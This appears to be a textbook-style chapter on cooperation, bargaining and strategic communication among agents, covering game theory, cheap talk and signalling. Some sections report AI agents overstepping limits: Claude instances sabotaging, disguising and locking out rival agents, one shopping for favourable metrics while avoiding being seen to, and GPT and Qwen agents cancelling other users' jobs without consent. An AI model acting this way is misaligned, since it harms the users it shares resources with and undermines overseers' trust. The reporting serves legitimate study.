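| Prisoner's dilemma, payoffs 3, 0, 4, 1 | −1 | 3 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Managers, doubtful customer | 6 | −3 | 0 | −0.8 |

The index does not predict whether agents will cooperate, because it averages over all the outcomes. An agent's best choice depends on how its options compare for each choice its partner might make. Interests are slightly less opposed in the milder prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, yet defecting in that dilemma is still the best response to anything the partner does. In the stag hunt, the gain from making the same choice is large enough that cooperating is the best response to a partner who cooperates.

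The index also assumes that the two agents' payoffs are in comparable units. Doubling one player's payoffs in the first prisoner's dilemma moves the index from −0.6 to −0.48, although neither player's preferences have changed. The index is safest to use where payoffs share a common unit, such as dollars or computing time.

### The argument from need

Cawsey and colleagues attribute to Galliers the argument that agents must be cooperative because their powers are limited and they need one another. But an agent may not need any particular other agent, because its own powers may be enough for its goals. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which two agents run software-testing services on shared equipment. One agent has 48,000 units of capacity, exactly enough for its own six batches of tests at 8,000 units each. The other has no capacity and twelve batches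 that need only 1,000 units each. If the first agent gave up one of its batches, it could complete eight of the second's. But the second has no capacity to offer in return, so the first has no need-based reason to share. If it shares anyway, it must care about the other agent or that agent's user, or have an obligation to be helpful.

An agent in the weaker position can look for something that the stronger one lacks. Miceli and Cesta describe how John, who needs Carol to reset the server, might use his knowledge of Greek. He has to get Carol to believe that she needs him for a translation and that he will do it only if she resets the server. The two jobs are otherwise unrelated, so John has to link them himself, by promising to translate if she helps or threatening not to if she doesn't. The two favours must also be of roughly comparable value. John's need gives him a reason to look for leverage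 over Carol, and helping her is one way of using it.

Even a fair trade can fail if it happens only once. Suppose Carol resets the server first. John now has his e-mail, and the translation would take him an afternoon. If he will never deal with Carol again and nobody can hold him to his promise, he is better off not doing it. Carol can foresee this, so she leaves the server alone, and they lose a trade they both wanted. Galliers knew of the problem from Axelrod, who held that egoists will defect if they meet only once, and have no incentive to cooperate if they know in advance how many times they will meet. Her argument therefore requires either the prospect of further dealings with no known end or some penalty for breaking a promise.

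John may not have to offer anything. The simplest strategy on Miceli and Cesta's list is to find someone who will do the job anyway. If Carol needs her own e-mail, John can wait for her to reset the server and then use it. This is free-riding, and it works because Carol cannot easily restore the server for herself without restoring it for him.

Free-riding becomes more damaging when a good needs many contributors. Imagine ten agents that share a software tool. Each can spend 5 units of effort maintaining it, which gives every agent, including itself, 1 unit of benefit. If all ten contribute, each spends 5 units and receives 10. But an agent's own contribution returns only 1 unit to it, so each does better by not contributing, whatever the others do. The tool therefore falls apart even though all ten depend on each other to maintain it. The agents cannot limit their help to those who help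 them, because maintaining the tool benefits everyone who shares it.

The argument also fails when an agent can take the resources it needs from other agents by force, without their agreement. On a shared computer, an agent with administrator privileges can cancel a rival's jobs and use the capacity itself. It can also threaten to do so, which may get the rival to help on terms it would never have accepted freely.

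The argument from need works in a narrower range of cases. An agent has a reason to help others if it needs something that they can and will withhold unless it helps, and if it has no easier way to get it. This gives the agent a reason to keep its side of that particular bargain, or to make others believe that it will, which is much less than having a cooperative character. The reason also tends to weaken as an agent becomes more capable, because it needs help with fewer of its goals and has more ways to get what it wants by force.

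### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Galliers drew on social psychology to trace conflicts to two kinds of scarcity. There may be too little of something to go round, or there may be position scarcity, as when one object cannot serve two functions at once. Position scarcity is harder to bargain over because there is nothing to divide.

Anthropic created a conflict of position in an experiment published in August 2026. Three instances of the same Claude model each worked on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held the server side of an application, written in Python, and each agent had instructions to convert it to a different language from the other two. No agent knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes with each model and observed each episode for up to four hours.

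With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own, and some disguised their programs as a rival's. Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes: force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one refused to take any further part; truce, where all three agreed on a way to settle the matter, such as by standing down; and no settlement.

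Mythos 5, the most capable model in the experiment, reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle. Hyrax, a software vendor that wrote about the experiment, reports that 61% of Sonnet 4.6's episodes and 60% of Opus 4.6's ended by force. Dozens of episodes with each model were left unresolved.

In many of the truces, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They left written apologies, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to decide. Since the application could end up in only one of the three languages, at least two agents had to fail their assigned task. A truce was therefore good only for agents that also wanted something else, such as a server that kept working. One agent running Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same class as Mythos 5, considered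 locking the others out. It called this "potentially harmful to real colleagues" and weighed it against an endless fight that would make the server unusable.

Some groups of Mythos 5 agents settled the matter by agreeing to compare how well the application performed in each language. The losers gave up their instructions and conceded the server to the Rust version. An agent is better off in a contest it might win than in an indefinite fight. The proposal was self-interested, though, as the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others and still favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

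More capable agents did not reliably settle conflicts sooner. Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before reaching any settlement, because the skills that help an agent understand a conflict also help it win one. Anthropic suggests that agents need two further things to coordinate, both of which an agent can lack even if it is very good at carrying out its task. One is the habit of considering what others want and how they will react, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do as they kept escalating. The other is the judgement to stop and defer to a human when instructions lead to a conflict.

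In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Need does not easily explain these truces, because an agent that has already shut out its rivals needs nothing more from them. The agent may have expected its user to object, or it may have a trained disposition to treat others decently. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Because the three agents were copies of one model with equal skills, the experiment also does not show whether a strong agent would be as willing to make peace with a much weaker one.

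### An agent for each user

Most shared resources can be divided, which leaves more room for compromise. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied four such settings: researchers sharing an overnight budget of computing tokens, software developers sharing the machines that test code before a release, patients sharing a fully booked clinic's calendar, and groups sharing a food order or a trip booking. In some trials each user had their own agent, and these agents could usually message each other. In others, a single coordinator acted for everyone.

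The coordinator did better in all four settings. The table gives the results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best possible outcome. For the clinic, the percentage is the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the patient who had to make way.

| Setting | Opus 5, own agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, own agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
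|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Code release | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic | 71 | 84 | 65 | 74 |

In the fourth setting, one user in each group had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator met that request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

When the number of users sharing the token budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Selfishness does not seem to explain this, because a selfish agent would have grabbed what it could for its user. Nobody decided which jobs should come first. Paliskara and colleagues then added a team leader that had no jobs of its own and told it to get the most value from the budget. This improved the results of Claude teams of every size, even when the leader could only give advice. Teams of four and eight users did better still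 with an instruction to rank jobs by value than with the leader. Each user still had a separate agent, so separate loyalties cannot have been the whole problem.

Agents running OpenAI's GPT models or Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 agents never did. (Another language model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.) Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it, presumably because somebody was at least reallocating the budget. But a higher total doesn't mean that the agents cooperated. A user whose job an agent cancels to raise the total may well prefer the outcome without the interference, and so may a user whose job the coordinator puts last.

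Separate agents can also waste a resource without any dispute over it. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between two services, A and B, without seeing each other's choices. Each group could have completed eight jobs by splitting between the services. But the agents all had the same prompt, and when they learned that A was working again, everyone in some groups chose A and left B idle. Each agent had responded sensibly to the news. If the agents had known the capacities, it would have been an equilibrium for each to choose A with a probability of 81%, and they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average. Agents that reason alike need some way to make different choices, such as a leader or a conversation.

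Conversation helps only if the message arrives in time. In the food orders and bookings, the agent that placed the order had been sent the user's particular request in 94% to 99% of cases, but it had received the message before committing in only 47% to 67%, since agents often ordered with messages still unread. Agents honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when they had received it, and 19% to 36% when they had not. Paliskara and colleagues reran episodes in which Claude teams had failed, this time blocking the agent from ordering until it had read its messages. Opus 5 teams met the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% in reruns without the block.

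## Strategic communication: choosing a message for its effect

In the food orders and bookings, the agents did send each other the users' requests, though many arrived too late. An agent with no duty to inform others has a reason to send a message only if it expects to benefit. Communication is strategic when a speaker chooses what to say or withhold for its effect on what others believe and do.

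An agent communicates strategically when it chooses a message for its effect on the hearer. A weather station that broadcasts the temperature every hour only shares information, because it sends the same report regardless of what anyone does with it. A strategic speaker may lie, but telling the truth often serves it better, and staying silent may too. A speaker that persuades by argument, as in the dialogues Parsons and Sklar studied, gives hearers reasons they can examine for themselves. It can select its arguments strategically, but a careful hearer will accept only sound ones.

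Galliers describes how a strategic speaker can try to change what a hearer wants or make it look unattainable. Suppose one friend wants to see the film *Angel Heart* together and the other does not. The reluctant friend might truthfully say that the film is full of gore, which may change what the first one wants, or that it is showing only out of town and she won't travel, which leaves the wish alone but makes it look hopeless.

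Many economists and AI researchers use "strategic" only for dealings between parties whose goals conflict. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2026) uses it for how effectively speech advances the speaker's goals, whether or not the hearer shares them. The wider sense is better here because even close allies have to decide which messages are worth sending.

### Four properties of an utterance

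Galliers defines four properties an utterance can have in relation to one of the speaker's beliefs. Suppose a rival robot crossed a bridge at nine and saw it close at ten. At eleven, the delivery robot asks whether the bridge is open.

| Property | What the speaker expects of its hearers | The rival's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Veracious | They will see that it wants them to share its belief | "The bridge is closed" |
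| Mendacious | They will see that it wants them to believe the opposite | "The bridge is open" |
| Revealing | They will see that it wants them to know what it believes | "I'm sure it is closed" |
| Concealing | They will not find out what it believes | Silence, or a change of subject |

Veracity and mendacity concern what the hearer is meant to believe about the subject being discussed, while revealing and concealing concern what the hearer is meant to believe about the speaker. An utterance can therefore combine one option from each pair. A mendacious utterance that conceals is an ordinary lie, which the speaker hopes nobody will detect. A mendacious utterance that reveals is irony, as when a guest says "That was a wonderful meal" and wants everyone to know that it was not.

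The rival could also answer, "I crossed it this morning." This answer is true, and it is veracious about the crossing. But it is mendacious about the closure, because the rival gives it to make the delivery robot think the bridge is open. Galliers's definitions depend on the belief the speaker is trying to produce, so this answer falls in the same class as the outright lie. A monitor that only compared an agent's sentences with the facts would not detect the deception.

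The trick works because agents in Galliers's theory assume that a speaker is truthful and forthcoming unless they believe something that suggests otherwise. They assume this because deception tends to damage later dealings.

To choose its words well, a speaker also has to predict the hearer's response, and the hearer is reasoning about the speaker in turn. Suppose a hostess asks a departing visitor, "Do you have to leave so soon?" The visitor has another appointment and knows that the hostess knows this. She concludes that the hostess did not expect her to stay, and takes the question as politeness. In principle, this reasoning about each other's reasoning has no end. Galliers proposed stopping after a step or two, because further steps would probably take more effort than they were worth.

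### What a message is worth

*Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee, 2001) turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation. In its Recursive Modeling Method, an agent starts with a table of its own payoffs and adds one or more models of the other agent's situation, each with a probability. Each model may include the other agent's own models of the first agent. The nesting stops where the agent's information runs out, and at that level the agent treats every action as equally likely. It then works up from there to predict what the other agent will do. The paper cites evidence that people also reason to a limited depth, with adults reasoning reliably about others' models to about four levels.

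The value of a message to its speaker is

value of M = expected payoff of the best action after sending M − expected payoff of the best action without it.

The speaker works out both terms, then sends the message with the highest value, or stays silent if no message has a positive value.

Their main example has two robots, R1 and R2, on a joint mission to gather information. An observation from point P1 is worth 2 and one from P2 is worth 4. Going to P1 costs R1 1 and R2 2, while going to P2 costs R1 2 and R2 1. Each robot counts the value of everything the two of them observe, minus its own travel cost, and a second observation from the same point adds nothing. These are R1's payoffs:

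| | R2 goes to P1 | R2 goes to P2 | R2 stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 goes to P1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| R1 goes to P2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| R1 stays put | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The best plan is for each robot to take the point nearer to it, which gives R1 a payoff of 2 + 4 − 1 = 5. But trees stand between R2 and P2, and R1 thinks there is only a 10% chance that R2 can see P2.

R1 therefore keeps two models of R2. In both, R2 knows nothing about R1's plans and treats all the actions it can imagine for R1 as equally likely. If R2 can see P2, it goes there, because that brings it 11/3 on average, compared with 2 for staying put and 4/3 for going to P1. If R2 cannot see P2, it knows only of P1. Going there brings it 0, because the trip uses up as much as the observation is worth. It therefore stays put, which brings it 1 on average because R1 may make the observation instead.

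R1 concludes that R2 will go to P2 with probability 0.1 and otherwise stay where it is. R1's expected payoff is then 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 for going to P1, 0.4 for staying put, and 2 for going to P2. Without a message, R1 therefore makes the longer trip to P2.

Now suppose R1 tells R2 that there is a better observation point behind the trees, and R2 believes it. R2 will go to P2, so R1 can go to P1 and expect 5. The message is worth 5 − 2 = 3 to R1.

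R2 may not receive the message, or may not believe it. Let q be the probability that R2 goes to P2 after R1 sends the message. R1 then gets 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, on average from going to P1, and still gets 2 from going to P2. Going to P1 is better only when q is above 1/4, and the message is then worth 4q − 1 to R1, which is 1 when q is 1/2 and 3 when q is 1. When q is below 1/4, R1 would go to P2 with or without the message, so the message is worth nothing.

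Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee give the threshold as a one-in-six chance that the message gets through. This is equivalent to a one-in-four chance that R2 knows about P2, because R2 might have seen P2 anyway (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/6 = 1/4). In this example R2 has little reason to doubt the message, since R1 benefits from what R2 observes and would gain nothing by sending R2 to an empty spot.

R1 can also use the formula to compare different kinds of message. If R1 instead announces "I will observe from P2", R2 no longer has a reason to prefer staying put to visiting P1. R1 then expects 3, so the announcement is worth only 1, and R1 would do better to tell R2 about the point. In another version, R2 can see both points, but R1 wears camouflage and R2 may mistake it for a bush. Announcing "I will observe from P1" is worth 2 in this version, and "I am not a bush" is worth 0.5.

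Sending a true message can lower the speaker's expected payoff. Information that an agent gathers for its own use can never hurt it on average, because the agent can ignore what it learns, but a speaker cannot make its hearer ignore a message. In one air-defence scenario, two batteries face two missiles. The first battery lowers its expected payoff by 1.26 if it announces that it will shoot at the less dangerous missile, and raises it by 7.31 if it announces that it will shoot at the more dangerous one.

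Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee showed four such scenarios to 32 graduate students. In the three where a message was useful, 69% to 84% of the students chose the message the method ranked first. In the fourth, no message was useful, but the students still leaned slightly towards sending one. The researchers also ran larger simulations with seven missiles, in which one battery could send a message before each round of firing. When both batteries worked fully, messages cut the average damage from 717 to 652 for pairs of programs and from 800 to 710 for pairs of people. These tests support the method as a way of coordinating, but both batteries wanted to limit the same damage, so neither had a motive to mislead the other.

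### Questions and requests

A self-interested agent has no reason to answer a question just because another agent wants to know something, since it considers only its own payoffs. It also decides whether to comply with a request according to its own preferences, as Galliers's robot Willie does.

A question can still work as an admission of ignorance. Suppose a single tree stands between R2 and P2, and R1 is 99% sure that R2 can see P2. R1 plans to go to P1 and expects a payoff of 4.96. Telling R2 about P2 would raise this to 5, a gain of 0.04, but if sending a message lowers R1's payoff by 0.1, R1 does better to keep quiet. Then R2 says, "I cannot see through the tree." R1 now expects R2 to stay put, and R1's best payoff without a message drops to 2. Telling R2 about P2 would now gain R1 3 − 0.1 = 2.9, so R1 tells it.

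R2 also has a reason to ask. It might estimate a 40% chance that there is a second point behind the tree, worth 2, with 1 deducted for the trip. Going there without asking has an expected value of 0.4 × 2 − 1 = −0.2. If R2 asks and can count on an answer, it goes only when the point exists, so the expected value is 0.4 × (2 − 1) − 0.1 = 0.3, where the 0.1 is deducted for asking.

R1 answers because it would lose nearly 3 if R2 remained ignorant. If R2's ignorance didn't hurt R1, R1 would say nothing and save the 0.1 it gives up by answering. A competitor might even take advantage of R2's admission of ignorance.

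Orders are useful in fewer situations. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee argue that a rational agent obeys an order when it expects a better result from obeying than from deciding for itself, counting the time and effort of deciding. For example, someone who hears "Duck!" is better off ducking immediately than working out why first. When the hearer has time to think, a speaker is usually more likely to persuade it by telling it something that makes the action attractive.

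All these agents look only one step ahead. An agent that expects to meet the same partner again has another reason to answer questions, which Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee discuss informally. Suppose answering R2's question lowers R1's utility by 0.1 and brings R1 no immediate benefit. R1 may later have a question whose answer is worth 0.3 to it, and R2 will answer only if R1 answers now. R1 should then answer if the chance of having such a question is above one in three.

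R2 can also get an answer within a single meeting by offering something in return, such as a promise to carry R1's equipment. R1 should accept if it expects to gain more than 0.1, after accounting for the chance that R2, like John with his translation, never delivers. In both arrangements, R1 answers because it hopes to gain from doing so.

### Conversation between opponents

A speaker who wants to mislead can often do it through what the words imply. *Strategic conversation* (Asher and Lascarides, 2013) analyses an American perjury case in which Bronston, under cross-examination, said that he had no Swiss bank accounts. The prosecutor asked whether he had ever had one. Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." This was true, but he had once had a personal account as well. A court convicted him of perjury, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction.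 It agreed that the answer was misleading, but held that the prosecutor should have asked a follow-up question.

In Grice's theory, hearers work out such implied meanings by assuming that the speaker is cooperating with them. The prosecutor didn't assume this, since he believed that Bronston had had a bank account, yet he still understood the reply as a "no". Asher and Lascarides conclude that implied meanings don't depend on shared goals. Listeners try to fit each remark into the conversation, and if they can read a reply as an answer to the question, they do. A speaker can therefore respond as a helpful partner would while pursuing opposing goals.

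A listener therefore has to decide first whether the speaker has committed himself to what he implied, or could plausibly deny having done so, and then whether to believe it. Asher and Lascarides call an implied meaning safe if the speaker could not plausibly deny having committed himself to it. Had Bronston said "Only my company had an account", the word "only" would have ruled him out, and he could not have denied answering the question. That implied "no" would have been safe to put on record, although it would still have been false.

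To test whether a reading is safe, the listener considers what the speaker could have said outright. Asher and Lascarides model the prosecutor's choice as a game. If he treats Bronston's reply as an answer, he gains 2 if Bronston is honest and loses 2 if Bronston is trying to mislead him. If he treats it as no answer, he gets 0. If p is the probability that Bronston wants to mislead him, treating the reply as an answer gives him 2 − 4p on average, which is positive when p is below a half. Most witnesses answer questions, partly because evasion looks bad to a jury, so it is reasonable for the prosecutor to treat the reply as an answer at first.

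But Bronston could have said "No", and he didn't. Suppose the prosecutor starts with p at 30%, and thinks that a straightforward witness would have said "No" 70% of the time and that a witness who wanted to mislead would never have said it. By Bayes' rule, p rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3), or 59%. Treating the reply as an answer now has an expected payoff of about −0.35, so it fails the test. The remedy, as the Supreme Court said, is for the prosecutor to ask a direct question that allows only a plain answer.

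A weakness of the test is that its result depends on the listener's suspicions as well as on the speaker's words. A more trusting prosecutor, who started with p at 10%, would end up at only 27% and would still count the implied answer as safe, though Bronston could deny it just as easily.

When speaker and listener want the same thing, it matters little that the speaker could have answered more directly. For example, a customer asks for two opera tickets in the dress circle, and the clerk offers two in the stalls. The clerk could have said "No", but offering other seats also lets the customer know what is available, which suits them both. The customer can safely conclude that the dress circle is full.

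Language models have judged this sort of talk poorly. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,325 questions and answers from cross-examinations in three American criminal trials, including those of O.J. Simpson and the heads of Enron, and had people judge how well some of the answers served the witness. Larger models agreed more closely with the human judgements, but models trained to reason at length often did worse, especially at spotting answers that harmed the witness. In one example, a lawyer asks a flight attendant whether she falsified an incident report, and she replies that a colleague once corrected one. GPT-4o recognised the evasion but judged that it hurt her, when it helped her avoid the charge. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well judge such answers better.

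### Planning what to say over time

If an agent lies for an immediate gain, listeners may disregard its later messages, and a one-step calculation cannot account for this. *How to Do Things with Words* (Gmytrasiewicz, 2020) extends the theory to agents that plan ahead and can lie.

He starts from the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. The agent cannot see the true state of the world. It keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these by Bayes' rule after every action and observation, and chooses actions for their long-run payoff. In an interactive POMDP, the agent also keeps probabilities for what the other agents believe and want. A communicative interactive POMDP adds messages, which count as actions for the speaker and as observations for the listener. At each step the agent chooses a message and an action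 together, so as to maximise

expected payoff now + γ × expected value of the beliefs that result,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts.

The listener allows for the possibility that the speaker is lying. For each possible state, it combines three probabilities: how likely the state was before the message, how likely the speaker is to have noticed the state if it is real, and how likely a speaker with those beliefs and goals is to send this message. It estimates the last probability from what the speaker would gain by sending each possible message. A parameter λ sets how strictly the listener expects the speaker to pursue gain. If the speaker can send either a true message or a false one, and the false one has a payoff 1 higher, the listener puts the chance of a lie at 73% when λ is 1 and at 95% when λ is 3.

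Gmytrasiewicz illustrates the model with two agents facing two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with gold. Each agent gets 20 if both open the door with the gold, loses 50 if both open the tiger's door, and loses 100 if they open different doors. They can also wait and listen for a growl, which they hear from the correct side 60% of the time. An agent that listens alone and hears every growl from the left needs seven growls to be 94% sure that the tiger is there, so it reaches that certainty at the eighth step. If its partner reports matching beliefs at each step, it is that sure by the fifth. Each report adds as much evidence as one more growl, because the listener discounts the part of its partner's belief that came from its own earlier messages.

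These two agents have the same payoffs, so neither could gain by lying. If one agent suspects that its partner has other goals, it has to consider that a report of the tiger on the left might be meant to make it open the wrong door. It then has to judge from each message both where the tiger is and whether its partner is a friend, and reports that conflict with its own observations make friendship less likely. Gmytrasiewicz sketches this case but leaves questions, orders and a detailed study of deception to later work. He also describes a prankster called Joe, who tells a friend on a mild morning that it is cold outside and enjoys seeing him come out in a heavy coat. If Joe plans far enough ahead, he will weigh the joke against the friend's revenge and the chance that the friend will never believe him again.

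In the model, every chain of nested models ends in a simple agent that takes messages at face value, and no agent can represent another as a deeper reasoner than itself. An agent that reasons through more levels or plans further ahead can therefore exploit one that reasons through fewer levels or plans less far ahead. Adding levels to defend against this takes much more computation. With ten candidate models of the other agent at each of three levels, an agent has to solve 1,000 planning problems, and a fourth level raises that to 10,000.

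## When a self-interested speaker can be believed

Modelling a speaker's reasoning level by level is a demanding defence against deception. Often a listener can simply consider what the speaker would gain from being believed. A message or promise is credible if a rational listener has reason to believe it. Cheap talk, which Farrell (1987) defined in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable communication, is the hardest kind to make credible. Sending such a message doesn't itself change the speaker's payoff, but the payoff does change if the listener acts on it, and this can be enough to keep the speaker honest.

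Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and a company that has to choose between a demanding job and an easy one for her. Sally gets 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the easy one if her ability is high, and 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the easy one if it is low. The company also wants to match the job to her ability. It can believe what she says about her ability, because a lie would get her the job she values less.

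Now suppose the demanding job is better paid, so that a less able Sally gets 2 from it and 1 from the easy job. She will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the company learns nothing from the claim.

### How much a biased speaker can convey

Most speakers fall between these extremes. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much such a speaker can convey in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In the standard version of their model, the speaker observes a state t, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and sends a message. The listener then chooses an action a. The listener's payoff is −(a − t)², so it wants the action to match the state. The speaker's payoff is −(a − t − b)², so it wants the action to be b above the state. Both sides know b.

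For example, an agent tells the scheduler of a shared machine how long its job will take, up to an hour. The scheduler wants to reserve exactly the time the job needs, but the agent wants three minutes more, so b is 1/20 when measured in hours.

The scheduler can't rely on exact figures from the agent. If it took them at face value, the agent would add three minutes, and if it subtracted three minutes, the agent would add six. But vague messages can work, because even the smallest exaggeration they allow may be larger than the agent wants.

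Suppose the agent can say only "short", "medium" or "long". Each message tells the scheduler that t lies in a certain interval, and its best choice is the midpoint. An agent whose job falls exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages, so the time it wants, t + b, must be halfway between the two midpoints. If the boundaries are t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on, this means

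tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b (here 12 minutes) longer than the one below it. Three such intervals fill the hour if they last 8, 20 and 32 minutes.

| Message | Time the job needs | The same, from 0 to 1 | Time reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 to 8 minutes | 0 to 0.13 | 4 minutes |
| Medium | 8 to 28 minutes | 0.13 to 0.47 | 18 minutes |
| Long | 28 to 60 minutes | 0.47 to 1 | 44 minutes |

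An agent whose job needs 7 minutes wants 10. Saying "short" gets it 4 minutes, 6 too few, and saying "medium" gets it 18, 8 too many, so it truthfully says "short".

A fourth message would not fit, because the second, third and fourth intervals would have to be 12, 24 and 36 minutes longer than the first, and these additions alone total more than an hour. In general, N informative messages are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. Four messages require a bias below 2.5 minutes, three a bias below 5 minutes, and two a bias below 15 minutes. If the bias is 15 minutes (b = 1/4) or more, the agent can't convey anything.

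This vagueness also hurts the agent. With three messages, the average squared gap between the time it wants and the time it gets is about 66. If it could bind itself to report the exact figure, it would always get three minutes less than it wants, and the average squared gap would be 9. It would gain by giving up the ability to exaggerate, but cheap talk gives it no way to do so.

Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in Crawford and Sobel's proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem with a corrected proof. Crawford and Sobel's model lets the speaker send only one message. Aumann and Hart showed in *Long Cheap Talk* (2003) that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has private information.

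Real markets show something like these coarse messages. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online bargaining exchanges. Items listed at multiples of $100 attracted offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. Backus and his colleagues argue that sellers in a hurry use round prices to signal that they will accept less. Patient sellers don't want to copy them because they would rather wait for a better offer.

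### When nobody listens

Cheap-talk games always have a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages mean nothing. Suppose the scheduler reserves 30 minutes whatever the agent tells it. The agent then has no reason to prefer one message to another, so it may as well choose at random. If it does, the scheduler is right to ignore the message. Neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone, even if b is 0 and their interests are identical.

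Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd for listeners to treat messages as meaningless when the two parties share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. People start with the usual meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

The opposite assumption, that speakers will reveal as much as any equilibrium allows, is also unsafe. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. The company will pay her more to choose the task herself as a manager than to carry out a task she has already named. In one equilibrium, she names the task before the company hires her. But this equilibrium survives only if the company interprets everything she might say, including "I won't tell you", as naming one task or the other. In a language as rich as English, she can refuse to answer and be understood.

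### Promises about one's own actions

A speaker can also talk about what it will do. Unlike Sally's ability, a future action is still under the speaker's control, so a listener must consider whether the speaker will want to carry it out. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when the speaker means to keep it.

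Suppose Susan and Roberto want to eat together and don't care which of three restaurants they go to. If Susan says "I'm going to the second one," her message passes both tests. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. And if she were going anywhere else, she would not want him to believe her.

"I will cooperate" is not self-committing in the prisoner's dilemma, because the speaker does better by defecting whether or not the listener believes the promise. It isn't self-signalling either, because a speaker that plans to defect also wants its partner to cooperate, which would give it 4 instead of 1. Even a listener that believed the promise would have no reason to cooperate.

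A listener that trusts every announcement can be badly exploited. *Games with Communication* (Aucher, Maubert and colleagues, 2015) models a player who revises her beliefs by always accepting her opponent's latest announcement, much as the success postulate requires. In one of its games, player A can stop at once and take $1, leaving player B with nothing, or let B choose between taking $100, which leaves A with nothing, and giving them $99 each. B promises to share, and A trusts him and lets him choose. B then gains a dollar by breaking his promise. A listener who applied the self-committing test would stop at once, and neither player would get $99.

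In the stag hunt, a promise to cooperate is self-committing but not self-signalling. It is self-committing because a speaker whose partner believes the promise gets 9 for cooperating and 8 for playing safe. It is not self-signalling because a speaker that intends to play safe also wants its partner to believe the promise, since it gets 8 if its partner cooperates and 7 if its partner plays safe. Robert Aumann concluded in 1990 that an agreement to cooperate in this game conveys no information about what the players will do.

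Joseph Farrell replied that whether the promise can be believed depends on when the speaker decides. If the speaker has already chosen to play safe, it will promise to cooperate anyway, and Aumann's objection is compelling. If it speaks first and decides afterwards, it is less clear that the objection holds. A speaker that expects its partner to believe the promise also expects the partner to cooperate, so its own best choice is to cooperate too. It has a motive to break its word only if it doubts that the promise has persuaded its partner. Charness observes that both views are internally consistent, so choosing between them requires evidence of how people actually behave.

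### What people do with such promises

Charness tested this with 252 participants in Barcelona, mostly students, who were paid according to their results and changed partners every round. One player in each pair could send a written note saying which move he or she intended to make. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, ran a similar experiment with 160 participants in Manchester, in which both players announced their intentions at the same time by computer. They compared a game that had Aumann's structure with one in which the safe move earned 800 points whatever the partner did. In the second game, a player who intends to play safe gains nothing by misleading a partner, so Aumann's objection does not apply.

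| Experiment | Both cooperate without messages | Both cooperate with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Charness, note before move | 16% | 86% |
| Charness, move before note | 13% | 38% |
| Clark and colleagues, Aumann's objection applies | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Clark and colleagues, objection does not apply | 2% | 70% |

Charness's results are strong evidence against the claim that a self-serving promise is worthless. They also support Farrell's point about timing, since promises had far less effect when the sender had already moved. In that version, some groups cooperated almost throughout, while others gave up within a few rounds.

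The Manchester results favour Aumann. When both players had announced that they would cooperate, both did so 93% of the time in the game where lying was pointless, but only 25% of the time in the game with Aumann's payoff structure. Charness then repeated the second game with one-way written notes, and both players cooperated in 84% of cases. The payoffs therefore can't explain the whole difference. Charness suggests that two simultaneous announcements are harder to interpret, that a handwritten note may carry more weight than a message on a screen, and that players in the two experiments may have had different expectations of each other. Aumann identified a real weakness in these promises, but how much it matters depends on how people communicate and what they expect.

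Writing messages by hand did not make people honest in general. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma, in which senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time but kept about one promise in ten. Receivers did not believe the promises and cooperated just as rarely.

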